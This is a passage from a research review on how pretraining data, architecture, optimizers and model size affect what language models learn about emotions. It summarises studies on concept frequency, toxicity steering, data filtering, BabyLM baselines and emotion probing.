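Two language models trained with the same objective and algorithm can still learn different concepts if their training text differs. One text may mention a concept more often than the other, in more varied settings, or with fewer mistakes. Text also leaves out some of what a picture or a recording contains. Researchers have measured or changed each of these properties, but mostly for concepts other than emotions, so we have to judge how far their results apply to emotions.

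### How often a concept appears

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, investigated whether a model represents a fact more simply when its training text mentions the fact often. For example, suppose a model reads *Miles Davis plays the*. It has a representation of Miles Davis, *s*, in a middle layer, and a representation in the last layer, *o*, from which it predicts *trumpet*. Many layers of computation lie between the two, but for some kinds of fact a short formula gives nearly the same result:

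o ≈ W × s + b

W is a fixed table of numbers and b is a fixed list. If the same W and b work for every musician and every instrument, the model has a linear representation of the relation between musicians and instruments. To test for this, the researchers used the formula to edit a representation so that the model would give a different answer, such as *guitar* for Miles Davis, and measured how often this worked.

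They then counted how often the two halves of each fact, such as *France* and *Paris*, appeared in the same stretch of training text. In OLMo-7B, the correlation between a relation's average count and the success of the edits was 0.82. Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time on average once the count reached about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J (6 billion weights) and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Larger models may therefore need fewer examples, although three models are too few to be sure.

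The timing of these appearances in training didn't seem to matter. After 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the total, common relations already had good linear representations. At any checkpoint, the model has made the same number of weight updates for every relation, so the number of updates alone can't explain why common relations have better linear representations than rare ones. Exposure to the facts is the obvious explanation, but the study didn't test this by changing the training text, and common facts may also appear in more varied sentences.

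A model can also state a fact correctly without representing it linearly. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits to this relation worked only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. The same could be true of a rarely mentioned emotion such as wistfulness, which a linear probe might then miss.

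For models that learn from captioned images, frequency has a more gradual effect. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as objects, scenes and actions, appeared in five collections of captioned images. They counted an image only if the concept was in both the caption and the picture. They then tested 34 models and found that performance on a concept rose by roughly the same amount each time its frequency was multiplied by ten:

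accuracy = a + k × log₁₀(number of training images)

The slope, k, is the gain in accuracy from a tenfold increase in the number of training images that contain a concept. As an invented example, suppose k is 10 percentage points and a model is 30% accurate on a concept that appears in 100 images. We would then expect 40% accuracy with 1,000 images and 50% with 10,000. The first gain takes 900 more images and the second takes 9,000.

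The relationship between a concept's frequency in the training data and a model's accuracy on it does not seem to come only from near-copies of the test images. Udandarao and colleagues tested a model trained on a set of 200 million images minus the 50 million most similar to the test images. Accuracy fell, but the relationship remained. It also held for models trained entirely on computer-generated images and captions.

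More than two-thirds of concepts almost never appear in these collections. The researchers built a test from 290 of the rarest, including eggnog and the wormsnake. Models were up to 20 percentage points less accurate on it than on ImageNet, the standard test. Among the most capable models, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.58 additional points on the rare concepts, so the gap seems to shrink as models improve.

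Neither study focused on emotions, which are harder to count than facts or objects. Merullo and colleagues studied only factual relations, partly because they are easier to count accurately. A search for the word *grief* would miss the earlier sentence about the widow washing around a cup. Still, words such as *happy* and *afraid* must appear far more than a few thousand times in trillions of tokens. If similar thresholds apply to emotions, scarcity probably matters most for unusual emotions and for common emotions in unusual settings.

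### Adding toxic text to pretraining

Researchers have to change how frequently a concept appears in the training data to find out whether frequency itself makes a difference. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for toxicity, which here means abusive or hateful language, in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. Like anger or contempt, toxicity is often conveyed by the tone of a passage, though it isn't an emotion.

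The researchers suspected that a network represents rare features less distinctly. A network usually has to represent more features than its representation has dimensions, so some features' directions must overlap. The researchers define a feature's *entanglement* as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other feature's direction.

In our earlier example, the fear direction was (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the anger direction is (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is

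0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96

Adding three units of the fear direction would raise the anger score by 2.88. If the anger direction were (0.8, −0.6) instead, its cosine similarity with the fear direction would be zero, and we could steer fear without changing the anger score.

Li and colleagues first trained tiny transformers, whose representations had only four numbers, on data with twelve features. When some features were rare in the training data, the directions for those features were more entangled than average. As the researchers added examples of the rare features, their entanglement fell toward the average for the other features.

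The main experiment trained language models with about a billion weights on the same amount of C4, a collection of filtered web text. The researchers added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive content, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They then trained probes on many small parts of each network to recognize toxic text. With 25% 4chan text, the average probe was only about one percentage point more accurate than with none, but more of the probes were highly accurate. C4 is not perfectly clean, so even the model trained without 4chan posts had probably seen some toxic text.

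The researchers found a larger difference when they steered the models away from toxicity and had a program rate the models' text from 0 to 100. The table also shows the loss on ordinary text, which rises if steering damages the model's predictions.

| Pretraining text | Steering | Toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.40 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.30 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.82 | 2.88 |
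| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 3.23 |

The model trained with 4chan posts was more toxic than the model trained only on C4 before steering, but much less toxic after both were steered. The comparison is most informative for weak steering, where the two models' losses are almost equal. With strong steering, the less toxic model also predicts ordinary text considerably worse. Adding more than 10% 4chan posts made steering less effective, though it still worked better than on the model trained only on C4.

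Pretraining text also affected how well post-training worked. After DPO, the preference training described earlier, the toxicity score was 38.86 for the model trained only on C4 and 27.45 for the one with 10% 4chan posts. An apparent effect of post-training can therefore depend partly on the pretraining data.

This is good evidence that adding some kinds of text can make a concept easier to control, but weaker evidence that toxicity itself was responsible. 4chan posts also differ from C4 in style and subject, and adding them increased the total amount of training text. If the result extends to emotion, a model trained on little angry writing might recognize anger nearly as well as other models but be harder to steer away from it without side effects.

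### Removing a topic

Removing a subject from the training data can have a much larger effect. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. For the most heavily filtered model, they removed documents containing two or more terms from a list of suspect vocabulary, which were 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. They reused some of the remaining text so that every model learned from the same number of tokens.

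The filtering seems to have worked. When the researchers scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous topics, and their general knowledge didn't noticeably decline. Ordinary multiple-choice questions were a less reliable test, because always choosing the longest answer got 46% of the original set right, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

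The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. After further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed topics, the filtered models still had less knowledge of those topics than models whose developers had tried to suppress it after pretraining. But the filtered models had kept the ability to read about the subject, and could answer questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

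### Removing a grammatical pattern

Models can recover other kinds of removed content from the training data that remains. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like *a beautiful five days*, which are odd because *a* normally goes with a singular noun. They found 2,448 such phrases in a collection of 100 million words, or about one in every 5,000 utterances.

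The researchers trained small transformers on this collection and tested them on new phrases of the same kind. A model got a phrase right only if it ranked the correct version above all four faulty ones, such as *a five beautiful days* or *beautiful five days*. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full collection scored about 70%. When the researchers removed every example they had found and trained new models, the score fell to 47%, still far above chance. A program that only counted sequences of up to four words scored 0% even when the examples were left in its training data, so copying short sequences can't explain the result.

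The models seem to have learned the pattern from related ones. English speakers also say *a few days*, and they treat a plural amount as a single thing in sentences like *five miles is a long way to go*. Removing both of these patterns as well made the models rate the unusual phrases 36.5% less likely on average. Removing a large random selection of other sentences had a smaller effect, so the loss of these particular patterns mattered.

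### When a concept disappears and when a model can infer it

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering training data can remove precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, such as scientific facts, but not general tendencies such as toxicity. They suggested this partly to reconcile their results with those of Li and colleagues and of another group that had filtered harmful text.

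The grammar experiment suggests that a slightly different distinction may matter, between missing concepts that the remaining text contains evidence about and those that it doesn't. The unusual phrases were rare and specific, yet models learned much of the pattern without them because other phrases followed similar rules. By contrast, cookbooks and court reports contain no evidence about which mutation helps a virus spread.

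The breadth of the filter also matters, because a concept is more likely to disappear if researchers also remove the evidence from which a model could infer it. The biology filter removed around one document in twelve, including many only loosely related to weapons, while the grammar filter removed one utterance in 5,000. In the grammar study, researchers also removed some of this evidence, including phrases like *a few days*.

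Fear seems more like the grammatical pattern than the biology. If we removed every sentence that contained *afraid*, *terrified* or a similar word, the text would still describe people who hide, whisper, lock doors and wait for test results. Barenholtz's test on Reddit comments without emotion words also suggests this, but the word vectors it used had been trained on text that included such words.

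### Varied examples and wrong examples

A further experiment by Misra and Mahowald separated the effect of variety from that of frequency. They divided the 2,448 phrases into two halves, one with a narrow range of adjectives, numbers and nouns and the other with a wide range. Each model learned from only one half, so all the models saw the same number of examples. Models trained on the more varied half generally assigned higher probabilities to new phrases of this kind, but there was little difference when the halves differed only in the variety of their numbers.

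This result supports the earlier suggestion that models learn a more general concept from varied data. A model might learn less about fear from a thousand passages about fear of flying than from a thousand about fear of dogs, exams, debt and the dark. However, the experiment tested only one grammatical pattern, and the result may not hold for emotions.

The same study also tested the effect of mistakes by putting 300 of the phrases, about 12%, in the wrong order. The results barely changed. The researchers then scrambled all of the phrases, as in *ninety whopping a pages*. Models trained on this version scored about 43% on the correct pattern, which they had never seen, and 37% on the scrambled one, which they had seen thousands of times. The rest of the English in the collection apparently outweighed the errors.

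O'Brien and colleagues got a similar result when they tried to mislead a model. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology documents to make them false, and added the results to the final phase of training. Filtering had already lowered the model's score on dangerous topics. The false documents didn't lower it further, and more training on them often raised it. The researchers suspect that even false text made the model familiar enough with biology to guess some answers.

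We might therefore expect unrealistic fiction to teach a model something about emotion. A melodrama may exaggerate how jealous people behave, but it still links jealousy with rivals, suspicion and hidden letters. Consistent mistakes are more harmful when little else in the data contradicts them, as with the actors who performed disgust slowly.

Captions often leave out what an image shows rather than describe it wrongly. Udandarao and colleagues called an image and its caption misaligned if a program found no concept that appeared in both. They found misalignment in 5% of pairs in LAION-400M and 36% in YFCC-15M, which comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr. A photograph of a sobbing child captioned *Day 3, Lisbon* adds to the number of sobbing children in the data without teaching a model to connect the image with any word for sadness. Models still performed better on concepts that were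 more frequent in the training data, but the study didn't test how much matching captions would improve performance.

### The missing experiment on emotional text

Nobody seems to have published the experiment suggested earlier, which would retrain a language model after removing emotional text from its pretraining data. The toxicity experiment comes closest, but it added text instead of removing it and studied toxicity rather than emotion. Without such a study, we can only estimate how much a model's emotion concepts depend on emotional writing.

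A good version could start with one emotion, such as fear, and compare models trained on the full text with models trained on these versions:

| Text removed | What the model would have to do without |
|---|---|
| Sentences with words such as *afraid* and *terrified* | The vocabulary of fear |
| All passages in which someone is afraid | Fear words and descriptions of frightened people |
| Those passages and accounts of danger | The situations that usually cause fear as well |
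| Passages on similar topics in which nobody is afraid | Nothing specific to fear (a control) |

The control should have as much text removed as the version it is compared with, and every model should train on the same total number of tokens. Otherwise a drop in performance might only reflect a lack of text about hospitals or the sea. Each version would also need to be trained with several random seeds.

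The researchers would then probe every model with the same stories, testing whether it distinguishes fear from anger as well as from calm. As a baseline, they would also need static word vectors built from each version of the text. They could follow up with steering.

Finding every passage that expresses fear would be harder than training a model on the filtered text. Li and colleagues trained each of their models in under 12 hours on 16 graphics processors, but a classifier would miss some passages, and even people often disagree about which comments express fear. One solution is to return a known number of these passages to the filtered text and check whether they change the result. If returning a few hundred has no effect, the result probably isn't explained by the classifier missing a similar number.

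A model would probably still learn a usable concept of fear if its training data lacked only the words for it. It would be surprising if the model also did well when the data contained no frightened people or dangerous situations, and this would suggest that it had learned more about fear from other emotions than expected.

### What text leaves out about feeling

Even a huge collection of text contains only what people write down. Writers often mention that a party was fun or a phone call upsetting, but they are less likely to record how tightly they held the phone or how their stomach felt, unless it was unusual. We might therefore expect a model that learns from text to match people better on the pleasantness of an experience than on its bodily details.

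Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They asked four language models to rate about 4,400 words, using the same instructions that people received in two earlier studies. Seven of the scales covered general properties, including valence, arousal and how easy a word is to imagine. Six covered the senses, such as how much a person experiences a flower by smelling it, and five covered action with different parts of the body.

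The researchers then checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | General (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Action (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 therefore met this standard for both valence and arousal. The standard is fairly lenient, because people disagree with one another, and failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. But the decline from general properties to the senses and action fits the idea that text conveys some parts of a concept better than others.

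Xu and colleagues note that arousal is closely related to bodily states, but they counted it as a general property because the question doesn't name a particular sense or action. A model can learn that *panic* is an arousing word from the words that appear around it, and can rate it correctly without knowing much about what happens in a panicking person's chest. Accurate arousal ratings therefore don't show that text captures emotion and misses only the body.

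GPT-4 and Gemini, which learned from images as well as text, matched people better than GPT-3.5 and PaLM did. As we would expect, the improvement was mostly in properties related to vision. It also seemed to extend to touch, perhaps because a picture of a cactus gives some idea of how it would feel. But the models also differ in other ways, so the improvement may not all come from images. A picture can also show only some signs of emotion, such as a clenched fist or a flushed face, and not others, such as a racing heart.

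Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see such comparisons as a way to separate what people learn from language from what they learn through their senses. This works only if a model's ratings are poor because it lacks information, which may not be the case. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which a model's ratings improved substantially after it was trained on some of the human ratings. The training may have taught the model how bodily experience relates to words, or helped it use information it had already learned from text.

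*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) found a clearer case of models not using what they have learned. The researchers gave 21 language models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or associations for each. Another model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the sorting by hand. Compared with people, the models gave more words that were merely associated with the noun and far fewer answers about emotions and internal states. The best model's pattern of answers correlated with the human pattern at about 0.37, while two groups of people would be expected to correlate at about 0.97. Larger models' answers weren't reliably closer to people's.

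The same models did much better when the researchers asked them directly to rate how strongly nouns related to things like emotion, touch or morality. The best model's ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.76, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89, and larger models tended to do better. So the models had learned a good deal about which concepts involve feeling, but their output rarely included this information unless they were asked for it directly.

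The use of text as a medium can't fully explain this, since text was evidently enough for fairly good ratings. People may write about justice mostly in connection with courts and laws, even though they think of anger or relief when asked about it. Post-training may also encourage models to answer with something like a dictionary definition. Giving the same task to base models and their post-trained versions would help distinguish these explanations.

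## What architecture, optimizer and scale contribute

A network can't learn a distinction that its architecture can't represent, whatever its training data or objective. For example, a model that averages static word vectors gives *not happy, just relieved* and *not relieved, just happy* the same representation, because they contain the same words. This is the clearest case of the learning algorithm limiting what a system can learn about emotion. Other choices of architecture, optimizer and size have less absolute effects, and researchers have seldom measured them on emotion.

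### Negation with and without attention

Suppose each word has two numbers, one for happiness and one for relief. *Happy* is (1, 0), *relieved* is (0, 1), and *not* and *just* are both (0, 0). The average over the four words is (0.25, 0.25) for both sentences. Changing the vector for *not* wouldn't help, because it would change both averages by the same amount.

A classifier could treat *not happy* as a single item, as the Yelp classifier described earlier did with phrases of up to five words. It would then need a separate weight for every phrase, and the weight it learned for *not happy* would not help it interpret *not remotely happy*.

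A transformer uses attention, which adds information from other words to each word's representation. For the current word, the network computes a list of numbers called a query. For every word that attention covers, it computes two more lists, a key and a value. In a model that predicts the next word, attention covers the current word and the words before it. The network scores each key against the query, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, using the same formula that turns word scores into probabilities. It then averages the values using these weights and adds the result to the current word's representation.

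In our example, suppose training has produced queries and keys that give a score of 3 to a *not* directly before the current word, 1 to the current word itself and 0 to anything else. The value is 1 for *not* and 0 for every other word, so the result measures how strongly the current word is negated. For *happy* in the first sentence, attention covers *not* and *happy*:

negation of *happy* = e³ / (e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.88

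For *relieved*, it covers all four words, and *not* no longer comes directly before the current word:

negation of *relieved* = e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁰ + e⁰ + e¹) ≈ 0.17

The next layer subtracts the negation from the word's two emotion numbers and replaces any negative result with zero. *Happy* keeps 0.12 of its happiness and *relieved* keeps 0.83 of its relief. If we now average over the four words, the sentences differ:

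| | Happiness | Relief |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors, either sentence | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| With attention, *not happy, just relieved* | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| With attention, *not relieved, just happy* | 0.21 | 0.03 |

This works only because the scores depend on position. Otherwise, *not* would have the same score for *happy* in both sentences. Transformers therefore need each word's position, which designers add to the word's numbers or build into the scores. A real network also spreads this computation over many layers. In GPT-2, for example, the sentiment of *doubt* in *Don't doubt it* changed sign only in later layers.

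A recurrent network can handle the same sentences without attention. It keeps a running summary of the text, in which it could set one number to 1 when it reads *not*, use that number when it reads *happy*, and reset it to 0 when it reads *just*.

Distance between words is a greater problem. In a recurrent network, the training signal reaches an earlier *not* only by passing back through every word after it. If each step preserved 80% of the signal, a *not* 30 words earlier would receive 0.8³⁰ of it, or about 0.1%. The network might be able to represent the effect of that *not* but never learn it. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction between the functions an architecture can represent and the ones training can reach. An LSTM's gates reduce the loss of signal without eliminating it, while attention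 connects distant words directly.

Word order may not matter much for recognizing emotion in ordinary passages, since static vectors did well on Barenholtz's stories. Architecture should matter more for negation, irony and changes of mood, where the vocabulary alone suggests the wrong emotion.

Comparisons of recurrent networks and transformers mostly measure prediction error, as in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, where LSTMs needed far more computation than transformers. For emotion, transformers' advantage seems to depend on pretraining. Without it, Wagner and colleagues' transformer predicted valence in speech worse than an older design did.

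### Small training sets and the BabyLM competitions

BabyLM is an annual competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a child might encounter. Entrants can use up to 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in Strict-Small. These limits prevent entrants from winning by collecting more text, but the results can reflect differences in data and computation as well as in objectives and algorithms. Under the 2026 rules, entrants can build their own dataset within the word limit, so the content of the data varies. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the standard tracks limit the words and the number of passes through them, but not the amount of computation.

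The organizers' own baselines make a cleaner comparison, because all the baselines in a track learned from the same corpus. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, trained three versions of GPT-BERT, a transformer that learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. The versions differ in how much of the training goes to each task. They also trained GPT-2, which only predicts the next word. The organizers tested GPT-BERT in two ways, by next-word prediction and by filling in hidden words. These are the average scores on language tasks:

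| | Strict, next word | Strict, hidden words | Strict-Small, next word | Strict-Small, hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, mostly next word | 60.2 | 62.0 | 56.1 | 56.7 |
| GPT-BERT, half and half | 60.1 | 62.7 | 54.3 | 57.3 |
| GPT-BERT, mostly hidden words | 57.8 | 63.0 | 54.0 | 57.3 |
| GPT-2 | 55.4 | – | 49.1 | – |

Changing GPT-BERT's mix of training objectives changes its score on the same test by at most 2.4 points. The version trained mostly on next-word prediction beats GPT-2 by 4.8 points in the Strict track and 7.0 in Strict-Small. Size can't explain the Strict-Small gap, because GPT-BERT has about 31 million weights there and GPT-2 has 124 million. But GPT-BERT's maximum learning rate was 140 times GPT-2's, and their batch sizes also differed, so we can't credit the whole gap to architecture.

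The choice of test can matter just as much. With the same weights, the version of GPT-BERT trained mostly on hidden words scores 63.0 in Strict when it fills in hidden words and 57.8 when it predicts the next word. A comparison of emotion concepts across architectures could have the same problem if the test suits one architecture better.

Changes to the architecture or objective have tended to work best among the competition entries. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), on the first round, reports that some of the most consistent gains came from these changes, careful preparation of the text and searches for good settings. Charpentier and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the third round. Curriculum learning, which usually means ordering the training text from easy to hard, was the most popular approach but not the most effective. They also found no strong relationship between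 computation and performance in the Strict and Strict-Small tracks.

However, the winners did not improve much on the baselines, if at all. In Strict-Small, the winner on language tasks scored 58.3, only one point above the best GPT-BERT baseline. This winner changed the objective by hiding the words that were hardest for the model to predict. In Strict, the winner scored 58.4, below the best baseline at 63.0.

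The 2025 round also measured how closely models resembled people, for example in which words took longer to read. Two versions of the method that won on language tasks in Strict-Small scored almost the same on language (58.0 and 58.3) but 26.7 and 8.4 on resemblance to people. Some of this gap may be noise, but it shows why a single performance score is a poor guide to what a model has learned.

The latest Strict-Small scores are in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reports the public leaderboard as of September 8, 2026. The team's own model, developed with an automated research system, had the highest overall score, 42.25. Their previous model scored 42.02, and the eight best entries from other publishers ranged from 40.67 to 41.80. These are leaderboard scores, not official awards. They aren't comparable with the 2025 averages because resemblance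 to people made up half of the weight in 2025 but counts for two of nine equally weighted scores in 2026.

The final training stage hid more of the nearby clues, so the model had to use information from earlier in the text. Suppose someone in a passage moves a key from a drawer to a box, and the model must then say where the key is. A model that has learned only that keys are often in drawers will get it wrong. Understanding relief may also require using earlier text, because a character who was frightened before a phone call may be relieved after it.

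The small models tracked such changes poorly. The two models by Yang and colleagues and the eight others scored between 16.59 and 29.40 on a test that asks where objects are after several moves. The test offered five possible answers in 2025, so guessing would have scored 20. Perhaps ten million words are too few to learn this skill with any of the algorithms entrants tried. None of the nine measures tests emotion directly.

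### Different solutions with the same loss

The optimizer can also affect what a network learns, even when the data, objective and architecture stay the same. Ordinary gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss for that weight. Adam, a popular optimizer for transformers, also divides each weight's step by the recent size of its slopes, so a weight with small slopes can change about as fast as one with large slopes.

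Suppose a very simple model calculates a fear score by counting fear words and frightened actions:

fear score = a × (number of fear words) + b × (number of frightened actions)

The only training passage has three fear words and one frightened action, and its correct score is 10. Any weights a and b that satisfy 3a + b = 10 give a loss of zero. Both weights start at zero, and the slope of the loss for a is always three times the slope for b.

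| | a | b | Score on training passage | Score with no fear words and three frightened actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 3 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Adam | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 7.5 |

Gradient descent and Adam both fit the training passage perfectly, but gradient descent produces a model that relies more on fear words than Adam's does. The optimizer matters here because several solutions fit the data. Adding a second passage with a different mix of words and actions could leave only one solution, which both optimizers would then find. The example doesn't show that Adam is better for learning emotion, because gradient descent would rely more on frightened actions if the training passage had more of them than fear words.

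Real networks have many more weights, and their loss can be low in many separate regions. Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers should choose optimizers partly for the kind of solution they produce, not only for speed. They illustrate this with small networks that classify handwritten digits.

Researchers trained a network on three versions of a set of digit images in turn, each with the pixels rearranged differently. They compared ordinary gradient descent, a version of Adam, and Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. All three started from the same weights, and the researchers tuned the settings separately for each. Over ten random seeds, the networks trained with Shampoo had the highest average accuracy across the three tasks because they forgot less of the earlier ones. Their representations also used fewer dimensions.

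In another experiment, the network learned to classify the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, the final network was accurate only on the last pair. With Shampoo, it still did fairly well on some earlier pairs, and its representations of different digits overlapped less. If the same were true of emotions, the optimizer might affect how easily we could steer fear without changing anger. But the networks are very small, and Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method.

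An optimizer can multiply each weight's step by a power of the weight's current size. If the power is 1 and the slopes are equal, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1. Small weights therefore tend to stay small, and the finished network relies on fewer connections. Researchers can get the same effect by changing how the weights enter the network's calculations, which looks more like a change of architecture. It may therefore be impossible to fully separate the optimizer's contribution from the architecture's, and this report treats both as part of the learning algorithm.

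In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) trained image networks for up to 4,000 passes through the data and measured how similar each layer's representations at different points in training were to one another. They describe three phases, in which the network first learns general patterns, then memorizes unusual or wrongly labeled examples, and then keeps changing after it fits nearly all the training data.

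The transitions between phases were sharper with gradient descent than with Adam, and sharper in a vision transformer than in ResNet, an older image network. The transformer's layers changed together, while ResNet's changed at different times. After sufficiently wide convolutional networks such as ResNet fitted the training data with Adam, their first-layer representations were closer to those of the untrained network than to those from the best point earlier in training. This didn't happen with gradient descent or in the vision transformer.

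These results show that architecture and optimizer affect how representations develop, but not that the finished networks have different concepts. The results could matter for training on emotion labels, many of which are wrong or disputed. If networks trained with one optimizer start memorizing such labels later than networks trained with another, stopping training at the same point could produce networks that have learned different amounts of annotator error.

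### Optimizers and rare associations

The optimizer may also affect how well a model learns things that its training text seldom mentions. Muon, a newer optimizer, splits each update to a layer's table of weights into independent directions and makes the steps in these directions about equally large. If a common association would produce a step of size 10 in one direction and a rare one a step of size 0.1 in another, ordinary gradient descent would move 100 times as far for the common one, while Muon would move about the same distance for both.

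*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon is better than Adam at learning rare associations in next-word prediction. It also cites a 2024 finding that Adam learns better than ordinary gradient descent from data with many rare items. The optimizer, as well as the text, may therefore affect how often a fact must appear before a model learns it.

The optimizer might also affect representations. Merullo and colleagues found that models tended to represent a relation linearly once its facts appeared often enough in the training data, and a different optimizer might change that threshold. A rare emotion such as wistfulness would be a good test. But none of these optimizer studies tested emotion, and a model could learn more rare facts without learning any new emotion concept.

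### Emotion representations in models of different sizes

Emotion directions don't require a very large network. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* reports successful steering in nine models, including the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. A separate emotion classifier detected a change in the expected direction in 37 of 40 cases. In GPT-2, a small increase in the strength of steering away from aggression and toward calm lowered the classifier's probability of anger from 0.945 to 0.041 and raised its probability of joy from 0.001 to 0.527.

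The study also measured how well separated the vectors for 20 emotions were, using the average cosine similarity between pairs, where lower values mean better separation. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion weights, scored 0.36, while Mistral, with 7 billion, scored 0.44. The 3-billion Llama model also scored slightly better than the 8-billion one, at 0.44 compared with 0.49. These figures come from tuned models and vectors based on text the models wrote.

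These results don't show that smaller models represent emotion better. Within SmolLM2, the score ranged from 0.36 to 0.96 across layers, a much larger difference than between models. Some networks also give similar representations to almost any text. In the 1-billion-weight Gemma 3 model, unrelated neutral sentences had an average similarity of 0.988, compared with 0.686 in the 3-billion-weight Llama model. Cosine similarities and steering effects therefore mean different things in different models. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and its list of nine models doesn't match the models in its separation results.

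Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, compared seven tuned models with about 1 to 9 billion weights. They used 36,308 GoEmotions comments, each with one of 28 labels, including "neutral". Linear probes tried to read the label from the models' representations. The researchers also asked the models to choose the label from a list. The table shows F1 averaged over the labels:

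| Model | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.376 | 0.055 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.404 | 0.225 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.378 | 0.242 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.368 | 0.208 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.360 | 0.250 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.365 | 0.245 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.401 | 0.289 |

Larger models gave better answers in every family, but the probe results show no consistent trend with size. In the Llama family, the probe does about as well on the smallest model as on the largest, although the smallest model's own answers are much worse. Some of the larger models' advantage may come from making better use of the information they represent, or from following the instruction to choose a label from the list. The probes also had the benefit of training on GoEmotions labels, so the two columns don't measure performance on the same task.

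Model size also made little difference to the main division among the comments. When Iyer and colleagues grouped the representations without labels, two groups gave the clearest separation in all seven models. These groups matched positive and negative emotion with a balanced accuracy of 78% to 84%, compared with 50% for guessing. The representations also contained finer differences, since the average representations for the 28 labels spread over roughly 8 to 12 dimensions.

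Certain emotions also tended to be grouped together. Fear and nervousness were one of the three most closely grouped pairs in every model. The three model families could have produced similar results because they were trained on similar text with similar objectives, or because all the models are transformers. The dataset may also contribute, because annotators often disagreed about which comments expressed nervousness.

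Neither study isolates the effect of size. The models come from different developers or releases, so their training text, training methods and architecture also differ. Iyer and colleagues treat their comparison by size as descriptive for this reason. Hollowell's study includes three sizes of Gemma from one family, but Google trained the largest by a different method. A benefit from size could go unnoticed if the smaller models had more suitable training text.

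The results suggest that a model with a few billion weights isn't necessarily worse at representing common emotions than one several times larger. They don't show how small a network can be and still represent these emotions, or whether a much larger one learns finer distinctions. To find out, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same text with the same method, then probe them with the same passages.

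### What efficiency gains measure

Better algorithms have clearly made language models cheaper to train. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That uncertainty is very large when we extend it over ten years:

| Time to halve the computation | Efficiency gain over ten years |
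|---|---|
| 14 months | About 380 times |
| 8 months | About 33,000 times |
| 5 months | About 17 million times |

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the innovations behind the gains. The innovations they tested at small scale or found in other studies explained less than a hundredfold improvement. The total rose to about 7,000-fold when they included the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grows with scale. Much of the measured progress may therefore depend on having enough computation to benefit from a better architecture.

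The share of models' overall improvement that came from algorithms is also uncertain, since Ho and colleagues estimated it at 41% in one of the comparisons described earlier and 5% in the other.

Even with an exact estimate, we wouldn't know which concepts the better algorithms helped models learn. Efficiency measures how much computation a network needs to reach a particular loss, and networks can reach the same loss in different ways. Tracking mood may lower the average loss only slightly, as in the example of Dana and her email. A network that didn't track mood could reach the same loss by predicting names or punctuation slightly better. If a network with a new architecture reached the same loss with a tenth of the computation, we still wouldn't know whether it tracked mood.

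More efficient training can help indirectly, because it lets a developer with a fixed budget reach a lower loss, at which point further improvement may depend more on learning patterns such as mood. But this benefit would come from training further, and a less efficient algorithm might also provide it with enough computation.

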